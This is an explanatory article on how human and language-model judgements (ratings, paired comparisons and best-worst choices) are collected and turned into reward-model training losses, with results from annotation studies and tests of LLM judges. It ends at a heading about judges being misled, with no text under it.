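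None of these formats produces close agreement. The researchers on Ziegler's team agreed on the best of four texts about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by guessing. Ouyang's labellers agreed on the better of two answers about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, these figures are 0.47 and 0.45. Ziegler's hired workers agreed with the researchers less often than the researchers agreed with each other, 38 percent of the time on how positive a text was and 46 percent on summaries of Reddit posts.

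### Grading a choice brings the scale back

A graded choice is a rating of the difference between two answers. In the earlier model, a person's rating is f(v + e), where f is their own way of turning impressions into numbers. A graded choice is f(d), where d is the difference the person perceives between the two answers. Leniency cancels out, as in any comparison, but each person still decides how large a difference counts as "much better".

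Suppose two readers both think one answer about bread is two points better than another. The first reader calls any gap above 1.5 points "much better", which counts as 3. The second uses "much better" only for gaps above four points, so they choose "slightly better", which counts as 1. If a developer weights choices by their strength, the first reader's choice gets three times the weight of the second's, although both readers had the same impression.

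HelpSteer3-Preference may contain an example of this. For general, scientific and coding prompts, annotators' choices clustered around "better" in one direction or the other. For prompts in languages other than English, they clustered around zero, because annotators more often chose "slightly better". Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first three groups, and a company called Translated supplied those for the last. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, and that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, may have been easier, so that the answers differed less.

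Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, and their choices clustered around zero. The coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones, yet produced strong preferences. It is still plausible that the two groups use the scale differently, but only having both judge the same answers could confirm it.

Many developers avoid the problem by ignoring how strongly annotators preferred an answer. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale but reduced each choice to which answer won before training the reward model. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) treated the "slightly better" choices, about 18 percent of the total, like any other preference. Cohere found that counting the strength of preferences didn't change how models ranked, but it still offered five options because they made annotators more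 confident in their choices.

### Translations rated alone and in pairs

OpenAI's early choice of comparisons had little published evidence behind it. In a footnote, Ziegler and colleagues report, without figures, that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores in early experiments, and that comparisons were "almost as useful" as scores in tests on artificial tasks.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) compared ratings and comparisons directly in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to use human feedback to improve a German-to-English translation system. An earlier attempt with 148,000 star ratings from users of an e-commerce site had failed, and the researchers suspected the ratings were too unreliable.

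Sixteen university students rated 800 machine translations of sentences from TED talks, one at a time, from 1 to 5. Fourteen students saw the same translations in 400 pairs and chose the better one in each, or said they had no preference. Both groups judged some items twice. The researchers then trained a reward model on each kind of judgement and used each model to train the translation system.

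The first two columns of the table give Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. The third shows how well the reward model's scores matched an automatic measure of translation quality. The last gives BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation and was 27.0 before training.

| | Agreement between students | Agreement with own earlier answers | Reward model's correlation with quality | BLEU after training |
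|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Ratings, standardised by student | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 28.1 |
| Choices between two | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 27.8 |

Raw ratings and choices produced almost the same agreement between students. Standardising the ratings raised agreement significantly, probably because it removed some of the differences in how students used the scale. Standardised ratings had the highest agreement, but their lead over choices wasn't statistically significant. Students were more consistent with themselves when choosing, although with so few people this could also be chance. They found choosing slightly easier, giving it 5.7 out of 10 for ease compared with 4.8 for rating.

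Ratings had a clearer advantage in training. Human error can't be the main reason, because the gap was similar when Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the students' judgements with automatic scores (0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for choices). A more likely reason is that the 800 translations produced 800 ratings for the reward model to learn from, but only 400 choices. Both groups had the same amount to read, so this is a fair test of which method works better for a fixed amount of reading.

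The researchers had picked pairs of translations that differed greatly in quality according to an automatic measure. That should have made choosing easier, but it also made the choices less informative, because a choice doesn't show how large the gap is. Comparison might do better with translations closer in quality.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), a later paper on the same line of research, criticizes researchers for adopting paired comparisons for summaries and language models without evaluating their reliability. That is a little harsh, since Ziegler's team did report how often people agreed. But agreement on comparisons alone can't show whether ratings would have been worse.

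### Ratings and choices that disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked whether ratings and comparisons favour the same chatbot answers. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small and now outdated language model. People rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between two answers or called them equal. The researchers then counted the higher-rated answer in each pair as the chosen one.

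For 500 pairs of answers, the two formats gave the same result only 40.6 percent of the time.

| | Choice: equal | Choice: first answer | Choice: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first answer higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second answer higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats produced different winners in 14.2 percent of pairs, which is still a large share because it is about a third of the pairs in which both produced a winner.

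People using the same format disagreed with each other about as much as ratings disagreed with choices. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7 percent agreement, counting half a point when only one side called the answers equal. By the same rule, the table above gives 63.1 percent agreement between ratings and choices. The comparison is rough, but much of the apparent conflict between formats could be ordinary disagreement between people. The answers that received conflicting judgements were also closer in quality than the others.

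Whether people rate or compare answers probably also affects their judgements. In one case, people choosing between two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating the answers marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. Seeing a second answer may have drawn attention to a different quality. That quality doesn't seem to have been length, since the answers people chose weren't longer on average than the ones they rejected.

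Some annotators may have had no firm preference, whichever format they used. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without a real opinion, or make one up on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two preference datasets, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Best-worst questions can't fix this, because people with no opinion can still answer them.

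Bansal's team also trained a reward model on each kind of judgement. They had too few human judgements, so they used labels from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, and people judged it against an answer from an older OpenAI model. When people chose between the two, Alpaca-7B won 33.9 percent of the time without a reward model, 39.2 percent with the one trained on ratings and 45.1 percent with the one trained on choices. When people rated the answers instead, the reward model trained on ratings did best, but by no more than a point.

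The researchers conclude that an evaluation favours models trained on judgements in its own format, but the evidence is much stronger in one direction. With 553 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so a lead of a point or less could easily be chance, while a lead of almost six points probably isn't. The models trained on choices may also have benefited from more data, since the team collected 46,500 choices for $600 and only 24,600 ratings for $150.

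### Training on both kinds of label

HelpSteer2-Preference is the closest published test of ratings against comparisons for a modern chatbot. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers, rated each answer, and then said which was better and by how much. Three to five people judged most pairs. The ratings and comparisons cover the same answers and come from the same task, unlike in the studies by Kreutzer and Bansal.

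The two kinds of judgement agreed closely here, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. This is partly because people who have just rated two answers are likely to make choices that match their ratings. The choices still added information, since annotators consistently preferred one answer 45.5 percent of the time when both had the same helpfulness rating.

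Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped the pairs on which people disagreed most or had no clear preference. This raised agreement on choices from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Agreement on helpfulness ratings after filtering was lower, at 0.79, but this isn't good evidence that choosing is more reliable, because the filtering produced much of the agreement on choices.

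They trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They then tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. The table gives the percentage correct in each category and the average across categories.

| Training labels | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
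|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Choices | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Choices weighted by strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Plain choices did worst overall, although they did best on reasoning. Weighting them by strength of preference left them only 0.3 points behind ratings. That difference is too small to matter, because a score on this many tasks has a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format makes little difference as long as the reward model uses all the information people gave. Training on the ratings first and then on the weighted choices gave the best result in the table, and a further adjustment to the model raised the score to 94.1.

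In this experiment, the same person rated both answers to a prompt, so there were few differences between raters for comparisons to correct. Many chatbot projects work this way, so the result is relevant to them, but it doesn't show what would happen if different people rated different answers.

In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that comparisons derived from separate ratings were poor training data for a reward model that learns from choices. They suspect that people who give two answers the same rating may still prefer one of them. Developers who want comparisons are therefore better off asking for them directly.

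Ratings also let a developer discard every answer below a certain level of helpfulness, a use that RewardBench doesn't test. This works because the reward model trained on ratings gives scores from about 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best model trained on choices gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7, which have no such fixed meaning.

Later work has not repeated this comparison with human judgements. HelpSteer3-Preference collected graded choices with written reasons, and its best reward models beat earlier ones by about ten percentage points on two newer tests. But the prompts, annotators and amount of data had all changed, so the gain doesn't show which format works better. Wang and colleagues had also stopped using RewardBench, because the best models scored above 95 percent and some of the tests contained accidental clues, such as right and wrong answers to mathematics problems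 being formatted differently. This weakens the earlier result, since a small difference on such a benchmark may not carry over to real use. *AIR* (2025) compared formats again, but with language models as judges, and got the best results when the models scored one answer at a time.

### No direct test of best-worst choices

No published study seems to have collected both best-worst choices and ratings from people for the same chatbot answers, then trained a reward model on each type of data. The case for best-worst preference data is therefore inferred from other domains, mainly words, faces and summaries.

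Existing studies don't settle whether people would judge chatbot answers more reliably by picking the best and worst than by rating them. Studies of news summaries give some support for picking the best and worst, but their results varied with the articles and with which quality people judged. Studies of paired choices don't settle the question because a choice between two answers collects less information per answer read than a best-worst choice among four.

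The second step is that more reliable judgements would produce a better reward model. Kreutzer and colleagues tested something close to this by keeping only the students whose own judgements were most consistent. For standardised ratings, agreement between students rose from 0.28 to 0.51, but the reward model's correlation with quality rose only from 0.22 to 0.23, and the translations did not improve. For choices, agreement rose from 0.24 to 0.39, but the correlation fell very slightly. Removing students also removed data, which may have cancelled out the benefit. Best-worst scaling wouldn't have that drawback, since it collects more information from each question, but a large gain in reliability may still bring only a small gain in the finished model.

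Which answers people see can also matter a great deal, because someone who wants a religious answer can't express that preference by rating four secular ones or by picking the best and worst of them. Zhang and colleagues found that when a language model generated four answers independently, only 15 percent of the sets included one that reflected traditional values, such as religious belief. When they asked the model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share rose to 60 percent, and all four training methods they tried got better at learning what people with different values prefer.

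## How could a reward model learn from best-worst choices?

In a study of words, each word appears in many tuples, so simple counts of best and worst choices can place it on a fine scale. In preference data, answers rarely recur like this. A developer might draw four answers about bread dough from a chatbot and have one reader pick the best and the worst. If nobody judges those answers again, the counts can only sort them into best, worst and neither.

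*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) quantifies this difference for paired comparisons. Visitors to the Arena website had compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, so the average model had taken part in over 26,000 comparisons. Typical training data contain only N/2 comparisons for N answers, because each answer appears once. Estimating a separate score for each of N items requires a number of random comparisons that grows at least in proportion to N log N, so N/2 is far too few.

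More readers would make the scores finer, but each answer would still be compared only with the same three others. A developer could also copy the word studies by sampling 16 answers to one prompt and arranging them in 32 overlapping tuples of four, so that each answer appears eight times. With 250-word answers, a single prompt would then require over two hours of reading, while the same 32 questions could cover 32 prompts with one tuple each.

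In practice, developers rely on the reward model to combine evidence from different prompts. The model calculates a score from an answer's text rather than storing one for each answer, so what it learns from answers about bread can affect how it scores an answer about pastry. Sun and colleagues compare this to predicting a new sports team's performance from its players and funding. In the simplest version, which dates from 1973, an item's score is a weighted sum of its features, and every comparison in the dataset helps to estimate the same weights. Current reward models use a neural network instead. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a network's predicted preferences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows.

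Each best-worst judgement therefore only has to move the reward model in the right direction, and thousands of these coarse judgements can add up to a fine scale. This reasoning doesn't require the answers in a comparison to share a prompt, and Sun and colleagues argue that comparisons across prompts can be more useful. Tuples with mixed prompts would link the bread answers to the tax answers, although a reader may find it hard to say which is more helpful.

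### From two picks to a loss

Developers train a reward model by lowering a number called the loss. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the reader's choice and log is the natural logarithm. For a choice between two answers, the Bradley-Terry model defines p as the exponential of the chosen answer's reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of both rewards. Developers can turn a best-worst choice into a loss in several ways.

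Suppose the exponentials of the reward model's current rewards for A, B, C and D are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and a reader picks A as best and D as worst. The table's last four columns show how strongly each loss pushes each reward up or down.

| Loss | Calculation | Value | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Bradley-Terry pairs | −log(4/6 × 4/5 × 4/4.5 × 2/2.5 × 1/1.5) | 1.375 | +0.64 | −0.13 | +0.13 | −0.64 |
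| Maxdiff | −log(8/24.125) | 1.104 | +0.46 | −0.16 | +0.16 | −0.46 |
| Best, then worst of the rest | −log(4/7.5 × 2/3.5) | 1.188 | +0.47 | −0.12 | +0.15 | −0.50 |
| Best-worst pair alone | −log(4/4.5) | 0.118 | +0.11 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |

A smaller value doesn't mean a better loss, because the four rows give the probabilities of different events. The last value is low because the reward model already gives a probability of 89 percent that A beats D, so training on this choice changes the model little.

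The five-pair loss treats the reader's answer as five separate comparisons with independent errors. The maxdiff loss treats it as one decision, in line with the maxdiff model of how people choose. The third loss treats it as two decisions, in line with the sequential model.

The best-worst pair alone makes the fewest assumptions, but it leaves out B and C, which the reader placed between A and D. The other three losses use that information. The reward model currently scores B well above C, but the reader chose neither as best or worst, so these losses lower B's score and raise C's. One such answer is only weak evidence that B and C are close, but the evidence accumulates over many questions.

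The first three losses take about the same time to compute, so computing time is no reason to prefer one of them. Each needs a reward for all four answers, and calculating those rewards takes nearly all the time.

### Why five pairs are not five independent facts

Suppose the reader misunderstands A and greatly overrates it. A's wins over B, C and D may then all be wrong because of one mistake. Five different readers, each comparing one pair, would be unlikely to make the same mistake. They could also contradict one another by preferring A to B, B to D and D to A, which a single best-worst answer cannot do.

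The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, shows how strong the link is. In this model, a person picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on, choosing each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If four answers are equally good, A has a 50 percent chance of beating C. But if A beat B in the same ranking, its chance of beating C rises to 67 percent, because A probably made an unusually good impression on this reader.

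Ignoring this link between pairs makes the data look more informative than they are. If ten readers pick the best and worst at random from four equally good answers, they produce 50 pairs. Treating those pairs as independent gives the smaller error that would be correct for 18 readers.

*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) explains that, under the Plackett-Luce model, two pairs from the same ranking are independent if they have no item in common, such as A and B in one pair and C and D in the other. A full ranking of four answers therefore contains six pairs but only two independent comparisons. When the method in that paper uses all the pairs from a ranking of k items, it gives each a weight of 1/(k − 1), so the six pairs from four items get a weight of a third each and together count as two. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) questions whether people's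 choices are independent even to this extent, and suggests that the independence may be an artifact of the model. For example, a reader who is tired or wrongly informed about yeast will probably judge both pairs badly.

Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a reward model on rankings of four to nine answers. At first they split every ranking into pairs and shuffled the pairs together. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. In a ranking of nine, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so one pass could show the model the same text eight times.

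They solved this by putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same training step and averaging their losses. The overfitting stopped, and the reward model predicted new comparisons much better. Training also took less computation, because the model processed each answer only once. For a best-worst question about four answers, the same method would average the five losses to 0.275, and the model would process four texts instead of ten.

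### Does splitting give the wrong rewards?

Averaging stops one question from counting as five, but the model could still learn the wrong rewards. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study full rankings. They assume that people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. Under these assumptions, they prove that splitting rankings into pairs leads to the true rewards as the data grow. Using the probability of the whole ranking does too, and with enough data its errors are smaller than those from splitting the same rankings into pairs.

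A best-worst answer is only a partial ranking, because it doesn't order B and C. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) notes that splitting such a ranking into pairs can be inconsistent, so the estimates may stay wrong however much data a researcher collects. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, state the rule for avoiding this under the Plackett-Luce model. If the analysis compares the item in one position with any item below it, it must compare it with every item below it. The five best-worst pairs break this rule because they compare the second-placed answer with the fourth but not with the third. A's three wins satisfy the rule, but using only those would discard the reader's choice of D as worst.

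The error is fairly small in the bread example. Suppose an unlimited number of readers judge the four answers according to the Plackett-Luce model, with true exponentiated values of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The five-pair loss would give a gap of 0.79 between B and C instead of 0.69, and a gap of 2.24 between A and D instead of 2.08. The middle gap is the most distorted because the method leaves out the comparison between B and C whenever both fall in the middle. All four answers still come out in the right order.

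Splitting choices into pairs can even help when data are scarce. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) points out that using every available pair increases the bias of the estimates but reduces their variance. A reward model mainly has to rank answers correctly, so slightly exaggerated gaps between scores may do little harm. Still, the maxdiff and sequential losses count each question once without special weighting, and they take no more computation. Each loss assumes its own model of how people choose, though, and readers of long answers may not follow either model.

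### Training on the best and worst of 64 answers

The simplest loss uses only the best-worst pair. It has been tested the most, though with a model choosing the best and worst answers. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained a base preference model on half of a set of human comparisons. For each new prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers, and the base model compared them in a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst. The researchers then trained a new reward model on an equal mixture of human pairs and these best-worst pairs.

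The table gives their results for short summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with human comparisons that weren't in its training data. For the win rate, the reward model picked the best of 64 summaries from a language model, and a separate model judged whether that summary was better than a single one from the same language model.

| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate |
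|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus pairs of two random summaries | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus the best summary and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus the best and the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

In all three kinds of added pair, the summaries came from the same language model and the labels from the same base model, so the method of selection probably explains most of the difference. Two random summaries are often close in quality, so the base model often mislabels them. The best and worst of 64 are much harder to confuse. Pace and colleagues checked the labels with GPT-4 and found that they became more accurate as n increased.

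The same should be true of people's choices. If a reader's judgements of the four bread answers follow the Plackett-Luce model, they will compare two random answers correctly about 75 percent of the time, and their best pick will be better than their worst pick about 89 percent of the time.

Best-worst pairs improved the reward models about as much as adding the same number of human comparisons, and sometimes more. One reason may be that the people compared text from other language models, while the best-worst pairs contained the kind of text the reward model would later score. The gains were smaller on datasets where the base model was less accurate. All the models tested are now long out of date.

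Pace and colleagues also prove that if the base model's estimate of every preference probability is within ε of the truth, the best-worst label is right with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε when n is large enough. For an ε of 0.1, that is at least 80 percent. The guarantee depends on the base model having no large errors, which is a demanding condition because a search through many answers tends to find the ones that a model overrates. The researchers looked for this problem and saw no sign of it with up to 64 answers.

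Keeping only the pairs the base model was most confident about improved the results further. But Pace and colleagues point out that in an earlier study, removing uncertain human comparisons made the reward model worse. They suggest that people's judgements of close pairs, although noisy, contain information that a base model's guesses lack. If so, a developer who trains only on people's best and worst picks may lose useful information by ignoring the middle answers.

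### When best-worst pairs fit the Bradley-Terry model

West-of-N shows that best-worst pairs can work, but not what a reward model learns from them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when a set of pairs fits the Bradley-Terry model. The pairs fit if each answer can be given a single positive score so that, for any two answers, the first answer's number of wins against the second divided by its number of losses to it equals the first answer's score divided by the second's.

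Pairs of winners and losers always fit the Bradley-Terry model if each winner is drawn from one collection of answers and each loser is drawn independently from another. Suppose A makes up 40 percent of the winners and 10 percent of the losers, while B makes up 20 percent of each. A beats B in 8 percent of records (0.4 × 0.2), and B beats A in 2 percent (0.2 × 0.1), so A wins 80 percent of the records that compare the two. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of its share of the winners divided by its share of the losers, which is log 4 for A and log 1, or zero, for B.

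The best and worst of one tuple are not independent draws, so a reward model may not fit them well, depending on how readers make mistakes. If readers' choices follow the maxdiff model and A's exponentiated value is 8 times D's, "A best, D worst" is 64 times as likely as the reverse, because the ratio is squared. The same is true of every other pair, so the reward model fits the data perfectly and learns the right order, but with every gap doubled.

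The Bradley-Terry model can't exactly fit the choices of a judge who never makes mistakes. If A beats D in every comparison, the model can predict that with certainty only if the gap between their rewards is infinite. Training can always lower the loss a little more by widening the gaps, so the rewards keep moving apart unless something else limits them.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies this case, assuming that the judge never makes mistakes. The researchers compare the real data with a simpler version in which the best answer comes from one pool of n answers and the worst from a separate pool of n. The two picks are then independent, so the Bradley-Terry model fits and there is a formula for the rewards.

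Let F be the share of a language model's answers to a prompt that are worse than a given answer, and suppose quality varies smoothly. The answer is the best in its pool if the other n − 1 are all worse, which has a probability of F^(n−1). It is the worst if the others are all better, which has a probability of (1 − F)^(n−1). The reward is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second:

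reward = (n − 1) × log(F / (1 − F))

Better answers always get higher rewards, but the reward depends only on how an answer ranks among the language model's other answers to the same prompt. Like a best-worst score, it therefore can't show whether the answer is any good.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the reward model trained on real best-worst pairs gets closer to this target as n grows, provided its rewards can't exceed some limit. The guarantee is weak for small pools because its bound depends on how likely a pool is to contain the best and the worst of all possible answers. If a language model writes its best possible answer once in a thousand tries, a pool of 16 will miss it 98 percent of the time. The researchers list small pools as an open question.

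A simple count suggests that the two versions are already similar with four answers. In the real data, the "best" answer is never worse than the "worst" one. When the two are chosen from separate pools, the "best" is worse one time in six with two answers per pool, but only one time in 70 with four.

### Should the pool be large or small?

The formula also shows why a larger n can help. The second column of the table gives the difference in reward between an answer that is better than 60 percent of the others and one exactly in the middle. The third column shows how often the best answer in a pool comes from the middle fifth of the language model's answers.

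| n | Reward gap | Best answers from the middle fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.22 | 10% |
| 8 | 2.84 | 1.6% |
| 16 | 6.08 | 0.03% |

A reward model trained on few examples makes large errors, but a wide gap between the best and worst answers makes those errors less likely to reverse their order. Larger pools widen the gap, but they also leave hardly any middling answers in the training data, so the reward model learns little about how those answers compare. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large pool size, n, when labels are scarce and a small one when they are plentiful.

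They tested this first on artificial data with 16 items and a known reward function. They drew the losing item at random instead of taking the worst in a pool. With few training pairs, larger pools gave more accurate reward models. With 8,192 or more pairs, pools of two did as well or better, and with 131,072 pairs they beat pools of eight by up to 10 percent. The researchers saw the same pattern when the loser was the worst item in a separate pool.

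The second test used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, with answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, chose the best answer in each pool and paired it with either the worst or a random one. Larger pools again helped most when there were few pairs. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs from pools of 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs from pools of two. With more data, reward models trained on small pools became as accurate as those trained on large pools, but never more accurate. Pairing the best answer with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one when there were few pairs, and about as well when there were many.

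The choice of answers in the pool also matters. Under the formula, the gap between two answers is wider when more of the language model's other answers fall between them. Pukdee and colleagues therefore suggest including many mediocre answers if a developer wants the reward model to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. In a test on safety data with pools of four, adding more low-scoring answers made the reward model more accurate, while adding more high-scoring ones made it considerably worse. The loser in this test was a random answer from the pool, not the worst one.

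### What changes when people do the picking?

The advice to use large pools when labels are scarce is based on counting each best-worst pair as one label, however many answers the judge has to read. In the UltraFeedback test, the 2,048 large pools contained 32,768 answers and the 8,192 small ones contained 16,384, so people would have to read half as much with the small pools for the same accuracy. A pool of sixteen 250-word answers would take about 17 minutes to read.

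A knockout tournament among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons over four rounds to find the best, and finding the worst as well brings the total to 22. Pukdee and colleagues argue that finding the best of n answers this way takes at most log₂ n comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds. Large pools make more sense for images, which people can take in at a glance, or when an automatic judge reads the answers.

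The assumption of an error-free judge also matters. In the UltraFeedback experiment, Skywork-Reward-V2 both made the choices and supplied the correct answers for the final test, so its choices were right by definition. People are much less consistent, as the disagreements between Ouyang's labellers show. Human error might strengthen the case for best-worst pairs, since extremes are easier to tell apart, but people will probably make more mistakes when they have to remember 16 long answers than when they read four.

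These experiments also trained on only one pair from each pool. When a reader picks the best and worst of four answers, a model trained with the maxdiff or sequential loss should learn more about middling answers, because these losses also use the two answers the reader didn't pick.

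## Does the advantage carry over when a language model is the judge?

Language models now do much of the judging that people used to do for training data and evaluation. A model doesn't get tired or stricter as it rates more answers, because it handles each request separately. If one model rates every answer with the same instructions, its leniency is the same for every answer and can't change which of two averages is higher. One of the main reasons for comparing answers instead of rating them is therefore much weaker.

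The advantage returns when a developer mixes labels from several models, or changes the model or the instructions partway through. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) notes that comparisons are steadier than scores under such changes.

Models also use some numbers far more than others when they rate. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.3-70B scored political texts from 1 to 9 and gave most campaign advertisements a 1 or an 8. Training data may contribute to this, because some numbers appear in it much more often than others. One large collection contains "25 percent" about five million times, but "24 percent" or "26 percent" only about a million times. Scores for chatbot answers crowd near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), preferred answers often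 scored above 8 out of 10, and rejected ones only slightly lower. Crowded scores produce ties, which comparing the answers directly might break.

### Three methods tested on GPT-3.5

Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) tested ratings, paired comparison and best-worst scaling with GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, in *You are an expert annotator*. The model judged the intensity of joy, anger, fear or sadness in about 7,100 tweets that people had scored with best-worst scaling for Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez. The researchers compared the model's scores with the human ones, then used each set of scores to train a regressor, a smaller model that predicts a score from a text.

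| Source of the scores | Correlation with human scores | Regressor's correlation with human scores on new tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Model, rating one tweet at a time | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Model, rating four tweets at a time | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Model, paired comparison | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Model, best-worst scaling | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| People, best-worst scaling | – | 0.78 |

Paired comparison has a weak regressor because it covered only 200 tweets per emotion, since comparing every pair in the full lists would have been too expensive. The rating rows show results for the best of six scales, and the choice of scale mattered a lot. When the model rated tweets one at a time from 0 to 1, with labels only at the two ends, the correlation was just 0.14.

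Bagdon and colleagues call best-worst scaling the most reliable method, but they mean that its scores agreed most closely with the human scores. They didn't calculate split-half reliability, because repeated answers from one model show how consistent the model is, not how accurate.

The comparison favoured best-worst scaling. Each tweet appeared in about eight best-worst questions, but the model rated it only once. The model also judged the same tuples that people had judged, so the same chance groupings affected both sets of scores. When the researchers made 3N new tuples, where N is the number of tweets, the correlation was 0.76, down from 0.78 with the original 2N. It took 6N new tuples to return to 0.78. Shared tuples therefore probably raised the original figure, though by much less than best-worst scaling's lead over ratings. They can't explain the better regressor, because the researchers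 tested it on other tweets.

The human scores also came from best-worst scaling, and this seems to have mattered more, since each method did better when people had used the same one. Bagdon and colleagues repeated the test on 1,250 news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100 for six emotions. When the model judged one emotion at a time, best-worst scaling had an average correlation of 0.58 with the human ratings, compared with 0.55 for the model's own ratings. When it judged all six together, as the people had done, its ratings did better, with 0.61 compared with 0.57 for best-worst scaling. People had given most headlines low ratings, and best-worst scores can't reproduce that because they only place each headline relative to the others in the list.

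Newer models can answer best-worst questions well. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with people's choices about as well as people agreed with each other.

### Can a model's ratings be made finer?

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, including every number on a rating scale. Suppose it gives an answer about bread a 60 percent chance of a 7, a 30 percent chance of an 8 and a 10 percent chance of a 6. The most likely rating is 7, but the average is 7.2. If a second answer had the chances of a 6 and an 8 swapped, its most likely rating would also be 7 but its average would be 6.8, so averaging separates two answers that would otherwise tie.

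Licht and colleagues tested language models as judges on three collections of political texts. Paired comparisons beat plain ratings, but averaged ratings matched or beat paired comparisons. With the largest Qwen 2.5 model and five worked examples, averaged ratings correlated with the human scores at 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66, and comparisons at 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56. The human scores came from paired comparisons, which should have helped the model's comparisons. Licht and colleagues conclude that the advantage people get from comparing didn't carry over to models in their data.

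But averaging requires the model's probabilities, and many companies reveal few or none of them. Averaging also changes little when a model is almost certain of one number.

Without averaging, comparisons can recover a lot of information that separate scores miss. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different numbers, and 60 percent of the pairs tied. When it compared the two answers directly, only 4 percent tied. Scores achieved 21 percent of the possible improvement over random choice and comparisons achieved 61 percent, so GPT-5 could often detect differences that its scores didn't record.

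Scoring did better than comparing, however, in two small tests with four answers per prompt. Scoring achieved 80 percent of the possible improvement with GPT-5 and 26 percent with GPT-4.1-mini, while comparing all six pairs achieved 69 and 12 percent and used more than twice as much text. But these tests had only 40 and 100 prompts, and GPT-5's scores had achieved 21 percent on 5,000 prompts with four answers each, so its small test was unusual.

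*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between scores and comparisons across the models it tested. Many models gave every reply the same score, which made those scores useless. When the scores varied, they could match people's judgements better than comparisons did. For Qwen 2.5 72B, agreement with people about coherence was 0.35 with scores and 0.25 with comparisons, where 1 is perfect.

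### When comparing makes a judge easier to mislead

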